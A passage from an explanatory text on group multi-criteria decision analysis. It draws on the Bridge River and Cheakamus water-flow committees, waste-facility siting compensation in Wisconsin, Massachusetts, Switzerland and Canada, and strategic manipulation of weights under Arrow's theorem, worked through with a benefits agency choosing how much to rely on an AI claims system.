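| C with a review team | 90 | 20 | 3 | 28 | 81.8 | 57.1 |
| D: AI decides all, human appeal | 200 | 10 | 6 | 14 | 20 | 75 |

The new option falls within the existing ranges, so nobody has to change their weights. It is the advocates' first choice, ahead of B. The managers like it less than plain C, because by their weights the team's work is worth about $1.8 million a year and costs $4 million. But they like it much better than B or A.

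### Narrowing the table with even swaps

A committee simplifies its table by dropping any option that another dominates, and then any criterion on which the remaining options hardly differ. With fewer criteria, more options may be dominated, so it is worth repeating both steps.

When the committee can't eliminate anything more from the table, it can use even swaps, a technique from Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa's book *Smart Choices* (1999). Someone changes an option's result on one criterion to match its rival's, then adjusts its result on another criterion to compensate. The altered option is imaginary, but that person judges it exactly as good as the real one. The two options now match on the first criterion, so it can be crossed out.

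B and C with a review team both have a gap of 3 points, so the analyst removes that column first. B has ten fewer wrongful denials per 10,000 claims, but the other option is faster and cheaper. The analyst asks the advocates how much shorter B's wait would have to be to make up for ten more wrongful denials. By their weights, it would have to be about 14 days shorter.

| Option | Denials | Waiting (days) | Cost (million dollars) |
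|---|---|---|---|
| B | 80 | 40 | 34 |
| B after the swap | 90 | 26 | 34 |
| C with a review team | 90 | 20 | 28 |

The two options are now equal on denials, and C with a review team is better on both remaining criteria. It therefore dominates the hypothetical version of B, so the advocates should also prefer it to the real B.

The managers would ask for a cut of only about three days, which leaves B with a 37-day wait, but they reach the same conclusion. So does anyone who would accept ten more denials in return for a cut of 20 days or less. The technique is useful in a negotiation because two groups can agree that one option is better without agreeing on how much a wrongful denial matters.

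However, in an experiment reported in *Path dependence and biases in the even swaps decision analysis method*, Lahtinen and Hämäläinen (2016) found that people reached systematically different results when they made the swaps in a different order. A committee should therefore try a second order before relying on the first result.

### Agreeing to a test on the Bridge River

Terzaghi Dam had left about four kilometres of the Bridge River essentially dry. After eight years of litigation and research, BC Hydro agreed to release an average of 3 cubic metres of water per second until the committee's plan was ready. Nobody knew whether a larger release would produce more fish. The "High Good" hypothesis was that more water would create more habitat and so more young salmon and trout. The "Low Good" hypothesis was that the extra water would be too fast, cold and cloudy for them in a steep, narrow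 canyon.

Failing, Horn and Higgins (2004), in *Using Expert Judgment and Stakeholder Values to Evaluate Adaptive Management Options*, analysed the choice by reporting fish in kilograms and costs in dollars. They decided against combining the two into one score with a utility function because it was "unwieldy and insufficiently transparent" for a group like this. The committee set aside recreation, scenery and wildlife at this stage because the test flows were very unlikely to do irreversible harm. It planned to monitor scenery and wildlife during the tests.

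Two biologists, one from the federal fisheries department and one from BC Hydro, then estimated the weight of young fish at each flow under each hypothesis. For every estimate, they gave a range they were 90 per cent sure contained the true figure. They also judged how likely each hypothesis was, and how likely an experiment was to identify the right one.

Among the fixed flows, 1 cubic metre per second had a higher expected weight of fish, less risk and a lower cost than 3, 6 or 9. However, the fish figures in the table relied on the judgment of two people who had worked closely together. Failing and colleagues would have preferred three to five experts.

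A programme of test flows looked better still. A fixed flow of 1 cubic metre per second had a 90 per cent chance of producing between 500 and 1,200 kilograms of young fish. For the tests the range was 800 to 1,400, because managers could choose the best flow after seeing the results. The committee changed the design to guarantee a test of 1 cubic metre per second, which the original might have skipped. It also postponed testing 9 cubic metres per second, which looked too expensive and might have damaged plants and wildlife along the banks. These changes cut the expected cost from $4.9 million to $3.5 million, and every member preferred the tests to any fixed flow.

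People who cannot put a price on something in the abstract may still be able to say that a particular price is too high. The analysts had earlier asked members what increase in fish would justify the cost of a higher flow. The answers implied anything from $90 to $35,000 per kilogram, and most members found the question meaningless or even mildly offensive. Later, when they had real options to consider, they unanimously rejected the flow of 9, which had an expected cost of about $1,400 per kilogram.

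### What happened to the fish

The experiment ran for 26 years, including a period before any release. Bradford, Korman and Sneep (2022), in *Adaptive Management of Flows in a Regulated River*, report the flows that the river actually received:

| Years | Average release (cubic metres per second) |
|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 0 |
| 2000–2011 | 3 |
| 2012–2015 | 6 |
| 2016–2018 | about 20 |
| 2019–2021 | 6 |

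The total weight of young salmon and trout was highest at 3, the smallest release, and declined as flows rose. The two biologists had thought this the more likely outcome, although the decline was gentler than they predicted. They also expected higher flows to cool the river in summer and slow the growth of fish, but this cooling did not happen, and fish were slightly heavier at high flows even after allowing for crowding.

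The total also hid a decline in young Chinook salmon, which matter a great deal to First Nations. The decline began as soon as the releases did, probably because warmer water in autumn and winter made the eggs hatch too early. A committee that had agreed to measure performance by total weight could have called the first release a success without noticing that there were fewer Chinook.

The flow of 3 cubic metres per second was supposed to last four years but lasted 11. Nobody tested the flow of 1, which had looked best on paper and which the committee had taken care to include. The clearest evidence against high flows came when equipment problems forced BC Hydro to release about 20 cubic metres per second, more than twice the flow that the committee had thought too expensive to test. Fish numbers fell sharply and did not recover in the three years after the flow returned to 6. The high flows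 may have changed the river or reduced the number of breeding fish. If so, the order of the tests affected the results.

### A trial for the benefits agency

A trial deployment could settle a factual dispute at the benefits agency in the same way. Suppose the advocates doubt that C with a review team would produce only 90 wrongful denials per 10,000 claims. By their weights, this option beats B as long as the true figure is below 98. The two groups could agree to try it on some claims and switch to B if the figure turns out to be above 98.

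A trial is worth running only if its result could change the decision. Suppose the advocates think that 90 and 130 are equally likely. Without a trial, the new option's average score for them is 73.5, so they would choose B at 78.5. With a trial that revealed the true figure, they could choose the new option if the figure was 90, scoring 81.8, and B if it was 130, scoring 78.5, for an average of 80.2. The trial is therefore worth 1.7 points to them, before counting its cost and the harm to anyone it wrongly denies.

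The trial must also be large enough to distinguish real differences from chance. If the true rate is 90 wrong denials per 10,000 claims, chance alone would typically move the count in a 10,000-claim trial by nine or ten. A trial of that size could distinguish a rate of 90 from 130, but not from 98. Reducing the typical error to four per 10,000 would take about 56,000 claims, more than half of the agency's yearly total, and someone would have to recheck the denials to find out which were wrong.

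Bridge River suggests that the agency should also set an end date for any trial, so that it does not become permanent by default. The agency should also report errors separately for each group of claimants, so that a good total does not hide one group's losses, like those of the Chinook.

### What happens if nobody agrees

The managers' response to the review team depends on what they would get without an agreement. The table shows which options both groups would prefer to each possible outcome of not agreeing.

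| If the talks fail, the agency uses | Options that both groups prefer |
|---|---|
| A | B, C, and C with a review team |
| B | C with a review team |
| C | None |
| D | None |

If the managers can impose D, which scores 75 for them, they have no reason to accept the review team at 57.1. If the law keeps the present process (A) in place until there is an agreement, refusing leaves them with 25, and the review team is much better for them. If they don't know which of the two would follow failed talks, and the scores can be averaged over those chances, they should accept once they think the chance of A is more than about 36 per cent.

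BC Hydro was in a similar position. Without an agreement, the comptroller would decide how the company ran its dams, and the company could still be prosecuted. A plan that the federal fisheries department approved would remove that threat. Carrying on as before was no longer safe, so the company had good reason to negotiate.

The province also made agreement cheaper for BC Hydro by refunding part of its water licence fees to cover the electricity it gave up, with a limit of $50 million a year for the whole programme. The limit discouraged committees from proposing very expensive plans, and the actual refunds will probably come to less than half of the approved total. Similarly, the benefits agency's managers would like the new option as much as plain C if the state government paid about $2.2 million of the review team's $4 million cost.

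### The committee that split

The committees reached consensus on 22 of the 23 completed plans. The exception was Cheakamus, where a dispute over water had begun before the committee met. In 1997 federal officials ordered BC Hydro to release more water for fish. The company appealed, and a settlement required it to release an average of 45 per cent of the water flowing into the reservoir until a plan was ready.

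The committee started with 20 members in 1999 and met 25 times. Late in the process, eight of the 16 remaining members decided that the committee's measures of fish habitat were inadequate because they undervalued the side channels that fisheries officials had built as habitat along the river. These members preferred the higher flows and wanted to monitor them for another three to five years. The other eight, including BC Hydro and the federal fisheries department, trusted the computer model. They argued that lower flows would create the most habitat in the main river and leave enough water in the side channels.

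Both halves said their flows were better for fish. Tests had resolved a seemingly similar factual dispute at Bridge River, but those covered both high and low flows, whereas the Cheakamus proposal was to keep monitoring the high flow that one half already favoured. Keeping that flow would also have been expensive, because the lower flows in the eventual plan let BC Hydro generate about $7 million more electricity a year.

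The committee finished in 2002 without an agreement. BC Hydro submitted a plan based on what Mattison and colleagues call the "majority view", although by their own count the committee had split eight to eight. The comptroller held public hearings, raised the minimum summer flow for commercial rafting, and cut the time before the plan's first review from 20 years to five. The plan took effect in 2006.

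Mattison and colleagues blame the failure partly on people from the rafting industry, who joined late and missed the discussion of tradeoffs. The interim flow probably made agreement harder too. Most plans offered fish more water, but this one took back some of the water they had recently gained. The Squamish Nation had not taken part in setting the interim flow and found it difficult to discuss reducing it.

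### Is consensus the right goal?

Reaching 22 agreements out of 23 is remarkable after so much litigation, but the negotiations excluded some of the hardest choices. The province limited in advance how far operations could change on the Columbia and Peace rivers, where four power stations supply 58 per cent of BC Hydro's electricity needs. According to a 2004 review that Mattison and colleagues cite, First Nations had doubts about the process but mostly did not block plans, because they saw the plans as better than the existing arrangements. An analysis of seven plans found that the chosen flows were usually better for fish than before, but not always the best available.

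Gregory, McDaniels and Fields (2001) argue in *Decision Aiding, Not Dispute Resolution* that consensus is the wrong target because focusing on it can obscure insights that decision-makers need and can lead to worse policies. They would rather help participants work out their values and compare options carefully, whether or not they end up agreeing. Their example is the Alouette committee, which did reach consensus, so their approach can produce agreement without aiming for it.

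The benefits agency could easily make the mistake they warn about. Both groups gain from B compared with the present process, so a tired committee might agree to it and stop there, even though C with a review team is better for both. A facilitator whose job is to get an agreement has little reason to keep looking, while one whose job is to improve the decision would ask for another option.

There is still a good case for seeking consensus. A group that the others can outvote has little influence, but if they need its consent, they have a reason to design a plan it can accept. If the managers had been free to choose D, the advocates might never have got their review team. People who have agreed to a plan also have less reason to fight it in court, which mattered to a company that had spent years in litigation.

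British Columbia's guidelines required committees to seek consensus but not to reach it. When a committee failed to agree, its report explained the disagreement to the comptroller. An article in Water Power Magazine about the Ash River plan suggests that people may have cooperated more readily because nobody required them to agree. That is only a guess, but the rule has the clear advantage that a member who holds out cannot stop the decision, and the comptroller, who makes it, still learns what the objection was.

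## Compensation and consent in siting waste facilities

British Columbia's committees argued about existing dams, but a company that wants to build a landfill or a nuclear waste repository has to ask one community to accept a new harm for the benefit of a whole region or country, which is harder. Paying the community is the obvious response, and Massachusetts and Wisconsin both passed laws based on compensation in the early 1980s. Wisconsin's law led to many landfill agreements, while the Massachusetts law did not lead to a single new facility in its first twelve years.

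### Why a payment should exist

The idea behind the Massachusetts law came largely from the academics O'Hare, Bacow and Sanderson. *Facility Siting and Public Opposition* (1983), their book, proposed that developers negotiate compensation with the people who would live beside a project instead of fighting them in court and in politics.

The economics is simple. Let G be the gain to everyone outside the host community, H the harm inside it, and K the cost of reaching an agreement. A payment P leaves both sides better off if

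H < P < G − K

Suppose a landfill is worth $50 million to a region and does $11.6 million of harm to a town of 2,000 people. If bargaining costs nothing, any payment between those two figures leaves both better off. If lawyers, studies and delays use up $40 million, the remaining $10 million is too little to cover the harm. *The NIMBY problem* (short for "not in my backyard") develops this point in a formal model. There, voters oppose every project when local rules force developers to spend heavily on things other than compensation. When those costs are low, developers pay compensation and voters can accept the project.

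The formula also treats the town as one person. Suppose the 200 people nearest the landfill lose $40,000 each and the other 1,800 lose $2,000 each. An equal payment of $10,000 per resident would cost $20 million, far more than the total loss of $11.6 million, and would easily win a referendum. The nearest 200 people would still be $30,000 worse off each. Paying each resident more than they lose would leave everyone better off, but someone would first have to find out how much each resident loses.

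Richman describes other practical obstacles in *Mandating Negotiations to Solve the NIMBY Problem*. A developer may not know who speaks for the town, and any resident it overlooks can sue. Each side tends to trust only its own scientific studies. Some benefits, such as tax relief, arrive years after construction, so residents have to believe the developer will keep its promises.

### Massachusetts and the Braintree incinerator

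Under the 1980 Massachusetts law, a community facing a proposed hazardous waste facility formed a local assessment committee, made up largely of officials, to bargain with the developer. State agencies reviewed the proposal separately. The law provided for arbitration if the talks reached an impasse. Neighbouring towns could also claim compensation. The rules of the Massachusetts Hazardous Waste Facility Site Safety Council required the developer to accept the amount that the council or an arbitrator set, and to sign a contract that the town could enforce in court.

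Richman counts five proposals in the law's first twelve years, none of which reached construction. In May 1987 Clean Harbors, a waste company, announced plans to expand its transfer station in an industrial part of Braintree, near Boston, and add an incinerator. This would save it from hauling some waste as far as Alabama and Arizona. State regulators judged the project "feasible and deserving" that October, and nearby municipalities formed a committee.

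In September 1989 the committee withdrew from the process. Clean Harbors kept collecting approvals while residents lobbied politicians, and by September 1990 all five candidates for governor opposed the incinerator. Later that month the Site Safety Council, which had approved the project twice, reversed its ruling. Clean Harbors gave up without ever meeting the committee to negotiate.

The committee had no formal veto, but it had a good chance of stopping the project through politics, which was better for it than a deal. Resources' *Protest, Property Rights and Hazardous Waste* attributes stalemates like this to uncertainty about who holds the right to decide. Communities act as if they can refuse, and they often succeed. The article proposes openly recognising their right to refuse and letting residents exercise it in a local referendum. A developer would then know whose agreement it needed,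 although a majority could still outvote the people living nearest.

### Wisconsin's landfills

The Wisconsin Legislature took a different approach to the right to refuse. Its law covers both landfills and hazardous waste. It gives the host town, city or village at least four seats on the local committee, and at least two more seats than the county and neighbouring municipalities combined. No more than two of the host's members may be elected officials or municipal employees.

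The committee and the developer can negotiate about almost anything except whether the facility is needed. They also can't loosen the conditions the state has approved, so a town can't trade its residents' safety for money. According to the trade magazine article *'Bribes' work in Wisconsin*, the agreements also cover opening hours, lorry routes, lighting, and what happens to the site after it closes.

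A developer that refuses to talk without good reason is not allowed to build. If the committee does the same, the developer no longer needs any local approval and can proceed with state approval alone.

If talks fail, either side can ask for arbitration starting 120 days after the committee's appointment. The state's Waste Facility Siting Board can then ask for final offers and must choose one in full, removing only items it has no legal authority to decide. This gives each side a reason to make a moderate offer. Suppose the board thinks $1.75 per ton is fair and the developer offers $1. A town that demands $3 will probably lose because the developer's offer is closer to $1.75, but a town that asks for $2 will probably win.

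A negotiated agreement binds nobody until the governing body of every host municipality approves it. If one refuses, the Wisconsin Waste Facility Siting Board's *Negotiated Settlement* explains, the agreement is void and the parties can resume talks, bring in a mediator or start arbitration. But an arbitration award needs no local approval. A town can therefore reject a deal without necessarily stopping the landfill. (It keeps some protection, because a state appeals court held in 1993 that arbitrators may set aside only those local rules that obstruct a facility arbitrarily or in a discriminatory way.)

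*Negotiated Compensation for Solid‐Waste Disposal Facility Siting* (Nieves, Himmelberger and colleagues, 1992) credits Wisconsin with "unusual success" in siting facilities for ordinary solid waste. The study found that larger landfills paid more in total but less per unit of capacity, and that communities got more when they took compensation as free or cheaper disposal of their own rubbish. *Compensation for Risks* (Himmelberger and Ratick) examines negotiations over 24 landfills. Wisconsin's siting law is still in use, and Eau Claire County's *Intergovernmental Cooperative Agreement* refers to successive agreements over one landfill, the latest of which took effect in September 2022.

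Money need not be the main part of a siting agreement. In 1992 Browning-Ferris Industries wanted to double its landfill near Madison from 22 to 44 acres and start taking municipal as well as industrial waste. American Family Insurance, whose headquarters stood less than a mile away, sued. The regional airport worried that household rubbish would attract birds into the path of planes. After six months of deadlock, the company turned to the siting law. In the agreement completed in February 1993, it got its expansion but gave up its plan to take municipal waste, limited the landfill's height and the number of daily lorries, and agreed to plant trees. It also set up a group of neighbours to deal with later complaints.

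Richman thinks Madison would probably be in dire need of landfill space without the law. That seems too strong, since the company won its expansion by giving up its plan to bring in municipal waste.

### Why one law worked better

Richman offers two main explanations for the difference. Madison's residents came to believe they could gain something worthwhile by bargaining, while Braintree's never did. The science was also easier in Madison, where the dispute was over expanding a familiar landfill. Braintree's incinerator was new, and its health effects were hard to judge. O'Hare and Sanderson, looking back on Braintree, also blamed political leaders who gave neither side reason to think they would defend the process.

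The rules about leaving negotiations probably mattered too. Braintree's committee left and lost nothing, while a Wisconsin committee that left could lose its say over the landfill. But two cases are not enough to tell how much each factor mattered, because the states differed in both their laws and the kind of waste. Wisconsin's record on hazardous waste, which its law also covers, would be a fairer comparison, but the evidence of the law's success comes from ordinary landfills.

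### A Swiss village and the offer of money

In 1993 the village of Wolfenschiessen in central Switzerland was a candidate site for a repository for low- and intermediate-level nuclear waste. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents. Interviewers asked them how they would vote at a town meeting if federal experts had examined the plan and parliament had chosen their community. The interviewers then repeated the question, adding that parliament would pay every resident a yearly sum.

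The share of respondents who would accept the repository fell from 50.8 per cent without payment to 24.6 per cent with it. The offers ranged from about $2,200 to $6,500 per person per year, and their size made no difference. When interviewers made a higher offer, of up to $8,700, to those who had refused the first, only one person changed their mind. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that acceptance also fell in a second survey, of 206 residents, from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent, a drop about half as large as the first.

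Frey and Oberholzer-Gee attribute the result to money crowding out civic duty. Someone who would accept the waste because the country has to put it somewhere may feel that a payment turns a public service into a sale, and at too low a price. In a wider review, *Motivation Crowding Theory*, Frey and Jegen (2000) find compelling evidence that payments can weaken people's own motivation and, under other conditions, strengthen it. Frey co-wrote both, so the review isn't an independent check on the survey.

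Residents might instead have taken the money as a sign of danger, reasoning that nobody would pay them thousands of dollars a year to accept a harmless facility. But few said they saw such a link when interviewers asked, and larger offers did not put more people off, as would be expected if danger were the whole explanation.

People can also refuse a payment because it looks like a bribe. This objection is hard to distinguish from the loss of civic duty, because in both cases people would refuse whatever the amount. But people who object to a bribe may accept the same sum in the form of a new school or cheaper waste disposal, agreed in public after the safety review, while people who have stopped thinking of the repository as a duty may be harder to persuade.

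The survey was also hypothetical, and the same people answered both questions, so some may have become suspicious when money appeared in the second. In the actual vote in 1994, by contrast, Wolfenschiessen's residents accepted the repository, with compensation for the community on offer. The canton of Nidwalden, which includes the village, then blocked it in referendums in 1995 and 2002.

The Swiss survey shows that money can reduce support, but not that it always does. Host payments are normal in the American landfill business. *Host Community Compensation and Municipal Solid Waste Landfills* (Jenkins, Maguire and Morgan, 2002) describes developers offering compensation in exchange for permission to build. People can put a price on a landfill's familiar nuisances, such as smells and traffic. A landfill also has an owner who makes a profit, so residents are less likely to think of accepting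 it as a civic duty.

### Asking for volunteers

Around 1990 Howard Kunreuther, Lawrence Susskind and other American scholars of risk and negotiation drew up the Facility Siting Credo, a list of advice for officials. It recommends looking for communities that volunteer, considering several sites at once, and making the host community better off. But officials should first get agreement that the present situation is unacceptable, and guarantee strict safety standards. The Credo also suggests contingent agreements, which set out in advance what the developer must do if something goes wrong.

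Kunreuther and two colleagues tested the advice in 1993 with questionnaires from people involved in 29 siting cases, both successful and unsuccessful. Siting succeeded more often when respondents trusted the developer and believed the facility met a real need. However, respondents may have remembered a developer as trustworthy because the project turned out well.

Canada followed much of this advice in its search for a place to bury spent nuclear fuel. In 2010 the Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which nuclear power companies fund, invited communities to come forward, and 22 did. By 2024 two areas remained, both in Ontario. In South Bruce, 51.2 per cent of voters supported hosting the site in an October referendum, a margin of 78 votes. In the north-west, about 77 per cent of voters in the township of Ignace were in favour, and its council declared the township willing to host in July.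 The Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, a First Nation near the site, voted in November to move to the next stage. On 28 November 2024 the organisation chose the north-western site.

Ignace's agreement is worth about 170 million Canadian dollars over roughly 80 years. The First Nation stressed that its vote was not final approval, and the organisation accepted that the project must pass the Nation's own regulatory review as well as the federal ones. Both hosts therefore got more than a yes-or-no vote, and the First Nation can still refuse the project after seeing detailed studies.

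Some groups dispute that the right communities were asked. The site is about 40 kilometres from Ignace and outside the township's boundaries. Eagle Lake First Nation, which says the site lies in its traditional territory, asked the Federal Court to review the selection. Other First Nations and residents' groups object because lorries or trains would carry the fuel past their homes for decades. Nidwalden's voters and Cumbria's county council stopped projects that bodies at a more local level had supported, so an organiser who seeks consent only from the willing host may learn late that another body can block the project.

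### What a bargain needs

A payment creates a binding and fair bargain only if four conditions are met. The host must be identifiable. Canada's organisation had to define the host, and others still dispute who it is. Somebody must have authority to speak for the host, as Wisconsin's committees do, or the developer will face new demands after every concession. The host needs a real right to refuse, because otherwise a payment is just a softer way of imposing the project. The promises must be enforceable, preferably by the people who would suffer if the developer broke them.

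Wisconsin meets three of these conditions but mostly does not give towns the right to refuse. Its agreements are binding and often improve projects, but a town that signs because arbitration would be worse has not consented as Ignace did.

### Compensation when there is no host community

The benefits agency starts in a weaker position than Wisconsin because wrongful denials fall on individuals scattered across the state, and nobody knows in advance who they will be. Some of next year's claimants still have jobs today.

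Suppose the managers propose option D, in which the AI system decides every case, and offer to compensate claimants out of the savings. Compared with option C plus a review team, D saves $14 million a year but causes 110 more wrongful denials per 10,000 claims, or 1,100 more a year. The two groups' swing weights imply very different values for that harm. These values leave aside D's shorter wait and wider gap between groups.

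| | Managers | Advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Value of avoiding one wrongful denial | $6,700 | $167,000 |
| Harm from 1,100 extra denials a year | $7.3 million | $183 million |
| Yearly saving | $14 million | $14 million |
| Can the saving cover the harm? | Yes | No |

Under the managers' values, some payment would leave claimants better off, but under the advocates' values, no payment would. Compensation can't settle this disagreement, because the groups can't tell whether there is anything to bargain over until they roughly agree on how bad a wrongful denial is.

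Paying the right people would be difficult even if they agreed. Dividing $14 million equally among 100,000 claims gives $140 each, which is little help to a family that has wrongly lost months of income. The agency could instead pay $10,000 to anyone who wins an appeal. If a fifth of the 2,000 people wrongly denied under D won, this would cost $4 million and leave the other 1,600 with nothing. It would also create a bad incentive, because the agency would save money each time somebody gave up. To find everyone it owed, the agency would have to recheck its denials, so it might as well have caseworkers correct them before they take effect.

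Faster decisions are also a form of compensation, like free rubbish disposal for a landfill's neighbours. Those neighbours get both the smell and the free disposal, but at the agency most claimants would get quicker decisions while the people wrongly denied would bear nearly all of the harm.

The agency could give claimants a right to refuse the AI system by letting them choose a caseworker instead. But if the caseworker takes 60 days and the system takes 20, that right has little practical value to a family without savings, which can't wait the extra 40 days. The agency would have to keep caseworkers' decisions reasonably quick, which would reduce the cost savings that made the system attractive. It also cannot treat applying for benefits as consent, since people who need the money have nowhere else to apply.

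It is easier to give someone authority to speak for claimants, though that authority would be partial. The agency could set up a committee on Wisconsin's model, with most members chosen by claimants' organisations, and bar it from bargaining away any claimant's legal right to appeal. The members would need to reflect the division among claimants, who split 56 to 44 over speed and accuracy in the Universal Credit survey. The committee could negotiate error limits, staffing and opt-outs, but it could not consent on behalf of people who never chose it.

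Wisconsin's arbitration could also work here. Suppose the managers' final offer is plain C, and an arbitrator gives both groups' scores equal influence. If the advocates ask for B, they lose by 56.1 to 64.75. If they ask for C with a review team, they win by 69.5 to 64.75. Advocates who might otherwise have held out for B would have a good reason to propose the review team themselves.

The agency can meet the condition of enforceable promises more fully than the others. It could agree in writing to have independent reviewers check a sample of denials, and to switch to option B if wrongful denials exceed 98 per 10,000 claims, the point at which the advocates would prefer B. A claimants' organisation would need the right to sue if the agency ignored the limit. Wisconsin's agreements also bind whoever takes over a landfill, and the agency's should survive a change of managers or software supplier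 too.

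## How participants and analysts can steer the result

The bargains and averages described so far use each group's weights as reported, so a group that knows how the agency will combine them may get a better result by exaggerating. A participant or analyst can also change which option wins without misstating any weights, by adding an option, setting a limit or choosing the order in which to compare the options.

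### Exaggerated weights

If both groups at the benefits agency answer honestly and the agency averages their weights, option C wins, although the managers prefer D and the advocates prefer B. The table shows the totals when one or both groups overstate their main concern.

| Weights that the agency averages | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups honest | 40.5 | 56.1 | 64.75 | 47.5 |
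| Managers put everything on cost | 38 | 39.25 | 58.5 | 60 |
| Advocates put everything on denials | 37.5 | 66.9 | 68.75 | 37.5 |
| Both of these | 35 | 50 | 62.5 | 50 |

If the managers falsely claim to care only about cost, they get D, their true favourite. They need to put more than 90 per cent of their weight on cost, even if the rest goes on waiting, where D is also strong. If the advocates respond by putting all their weight on denials, C wins again.

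The advocates have less to gain by lying than the managers do, because C is only 25 points behind B on denials and on the gap, but 50 points behind D on cost. Even if the managers are honest and the advocates put all their weight on denials, C stays 1.9 points ahead of B, and no other weights the advocates could give would put B first.

When both groups exaggerate, the agency makes the same choice as it would if both were honest, but the exaggeration can still change a later decision. The average weights are now split equally between denials and cost, with nothing on waiting or the gap. If someone then suggests C with a review team, it scores 60.8 against 62.5 for plain C, and the agency would turn it down. With honest weights, C with a review team would win by 69.5 to 64.75.

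### Adding an option nobody wants

Suppose an advocate proposes option F, which matches B in every way except that it costs $74 million a year. Nobody would choose F, because B does the same for $40 million less. But the agency scores cost from 0 for the most expensive option to 100 for the cheapest, and F widens the gap between those two from $20 million to $60 million. If the agency rescales the cost scores and keeps its averaged weights, the value of C's $10 million saving over B falls from 13.75 points to 4.6, and B overtakes C.

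The managers could use the same trick by adding option G, which is D without the human appeal. G produces 450 wrongful denials per 10,000 claims, which widens the range for denials and makes D's record look less bad.

| Option | Original four | With F added | With G added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40.5 | 55.2 | 52.3 |
| B | 56.1 | 74.5 | 56.1 |
| C | 64.75 | 73.9 | 70.7 |
| D | 47.5 | 47.5 | 71.1 |

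The mistake is to keep the old weights. As with option E, the range of costs has tripled, so the raw weight on cost should triple too, from 0.275 to 0.825. The weights then add up to 1.55, and dividing each weight by that total puts C ahead of B again, by 77.3 to 71.7. The same kind of correction undoes the effect of G. However, the experiments on swing weighting found that people rarely adjust their weights this far without help, so the trick could work on a group answering in good faith.

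Screening out dominated options first would remove F and G, since B dominates F and D dominates G. It would leave E, a serious option that no other option dominates, even though E has the same effect on B and C as F does.

Fixed scales, which Monat recommended, are a safer defence. If 0 and 100 on cost always mean $34 million and $14 million, F scores only 1.1 overall and C still ranks first. The agency could instead refuse to consider new options, but that would also have ruled out the review team.

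### Limits and the order of comparison

Minimum standards can steer a decision more strongly than weights. Of the original four options, only B meets a limit of 100 wrongful denials per 10,000 claims. Only C and D meet a 30-day limit on waiting, and a rule that no option may cost more than the present process removes B. Each of these limits is defensible, so once the table is public it is hard to tell whether someone is proposing a limit on principle or to favor a particular option. The agency should therefore agree on any limits before it sees the estimates.

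Changing the criteria can have a similar effect, as the earlier examples of near-duplicate criteria and a missing cost column showed. It can also give an analyst control over the winner. Suppose the agency leaves out waiting and prefers whichever of two options is better on most of the other three criteria. A beats B on the gap and cost. B beats C on denials and the gap. C beats A on denials and cost. (D loses to all of them.)

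An analyst who compares options two at a time and discards the loser can make any of the three win by choosing which pair to compare first. If the analyst starts with A and B, C wins. Starting with B and C makes A win, and starting with A and C makes B win.

### What Arrow's theorem means for criteria

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this kind of trouble is unavoidable for any method that uses only rankings. His theorem concerns voters, and Keeney (1975), in *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility*, sets out its five conditions. With criteria in place of voters, they are roughly these:

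1. There are at least two criteria and three options, and the method gives an overall ranking whatever the order of the options on each criterion.
2. Moving an option up on some criterion never moves it down overall.
3. Removing an option leaves the order of the others unchanged.
4. For any two options, either could come out ahead, given the right results.
5. No single criterion always decides.

No method can meet all five conditions. ELECTRE I's pairwise comparisons meet the third but may not produce a ranking. PROMETHEE II always produces a ranking but does not meet the third condition, which is why removing the present process changed which option ranked first.

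The additive model avoids the theorem because it also uses the size of the differences between options. But if the agency rescales the scores without adjusting the weights, as it did when option F was added, it breaks the third condition.

### Can any method prevent strategic answers?

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite each proved that a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. This holds for any voting rule that picks one winner, accepts any ranking from each voter, and has at least three possible winners, unless one voter always decides. Gibbard's version also covers rules that ask for numbers, so asking for weights instead of rankings does not by itself remove the incentive to misreport.

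The theorem shows that opportunities to lie exist, but not that they are common or that every group has one. The advocates have none if the managers are honest. The theorem assumes that people might rank the options in any order, which isn't true of people whose preferences fit the additive model. For example, the average of B's and D's scores is 50 on denials, 70 on waiting, 37.5 on the gap and 50 on cost. C is at least as good on all four, so no set of weights can put both B and D above C.

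The agency can avoid this problem if it has already ruled out A. The other three options can be ordered B, C, D so that everybody likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. A committee with an odd number of members can then list their favourites in that order and choose the middle one. No member can gain by lying about their favourite, because a false answer either leaves the middle choice where it was or moves it further from that member's favourite. However, this method ignores how strongly members feel about the options.

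### Putting two groups on one scale

Averaging assumes that a point means the same to both groups. *Decision Analysis Incorporating Preferences of Groups* (Kirkwood, 1972) gives the example of a host who can make only one drink for two guests. The guests score each drink from 1 to 10. One gives coffee 6, tea 4 and hot chocolate 3, and the other gives coffee 6, tea 7 and hot chocolate 8. Coffee has the highest total, but the first guest may give a 1 to a barely acceptable drink, while the second keeps 1 to 3 for unacceptable ones. Better questions can reduce this ambiguity, but the host still has to judge which scores represent the same level of liking.

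When the benefits agency averages its two groups' scores, it assumes that going from the worst result on every criterion to the best is equally valuable to each group. Measured in dollars, that improvement is worth $400 million to the advocates, who gave 0.05 of their weight to saving $20 million, and $40 million to the managers, who gave the same saving 0.50. If the agency adds up the groups' dollar values, B wins with $327.5 million to C's $293 million. Neither method is neutral, because averaging scores gives the groups equal influence and adding dollar values gives more influence to whichever group cares less about money.

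Keeney rewrites Arrow's conditions for utilities, which are numbers that also show strength of preference, and finds that many rules satisfy them. When outcomes are uncertain and the group's score depends only on each member's expected utility, the rule has to be a weighted sum:

u = Σ kᵢuᵢ, with no kᵢ negative and at least two positive

Here uᵢ is the utility of person or group i, and kᵢ is the weight it receives. Setting the constants means deciding, for example, whether it is better to raise the advocates' utility from 0 to 100 or to raise the managers' by the same amount. A single decision-maker could make that judgment, or the members could try to agree on it, though Keeney accepts that they will sometimes fail to agree.

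The sum also doesn't account for fairness. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two groups gets everything under one plan, and whether both get everything or both get nothing under another. The two plans have the same score under the sum, though many people would find the second fairer. Kirkwood describes conditions that also allow a multiplicative form, such as 0.4u₁ + 0.4u₂ + 0.2u₁u₂, which gives the first plan 0.4 and the second 0.5. Keeney and Kirkwood discuss which conditions suit which kinds of group decision in *Group Decision Making Using Cardinal Social Welfare Functions*.

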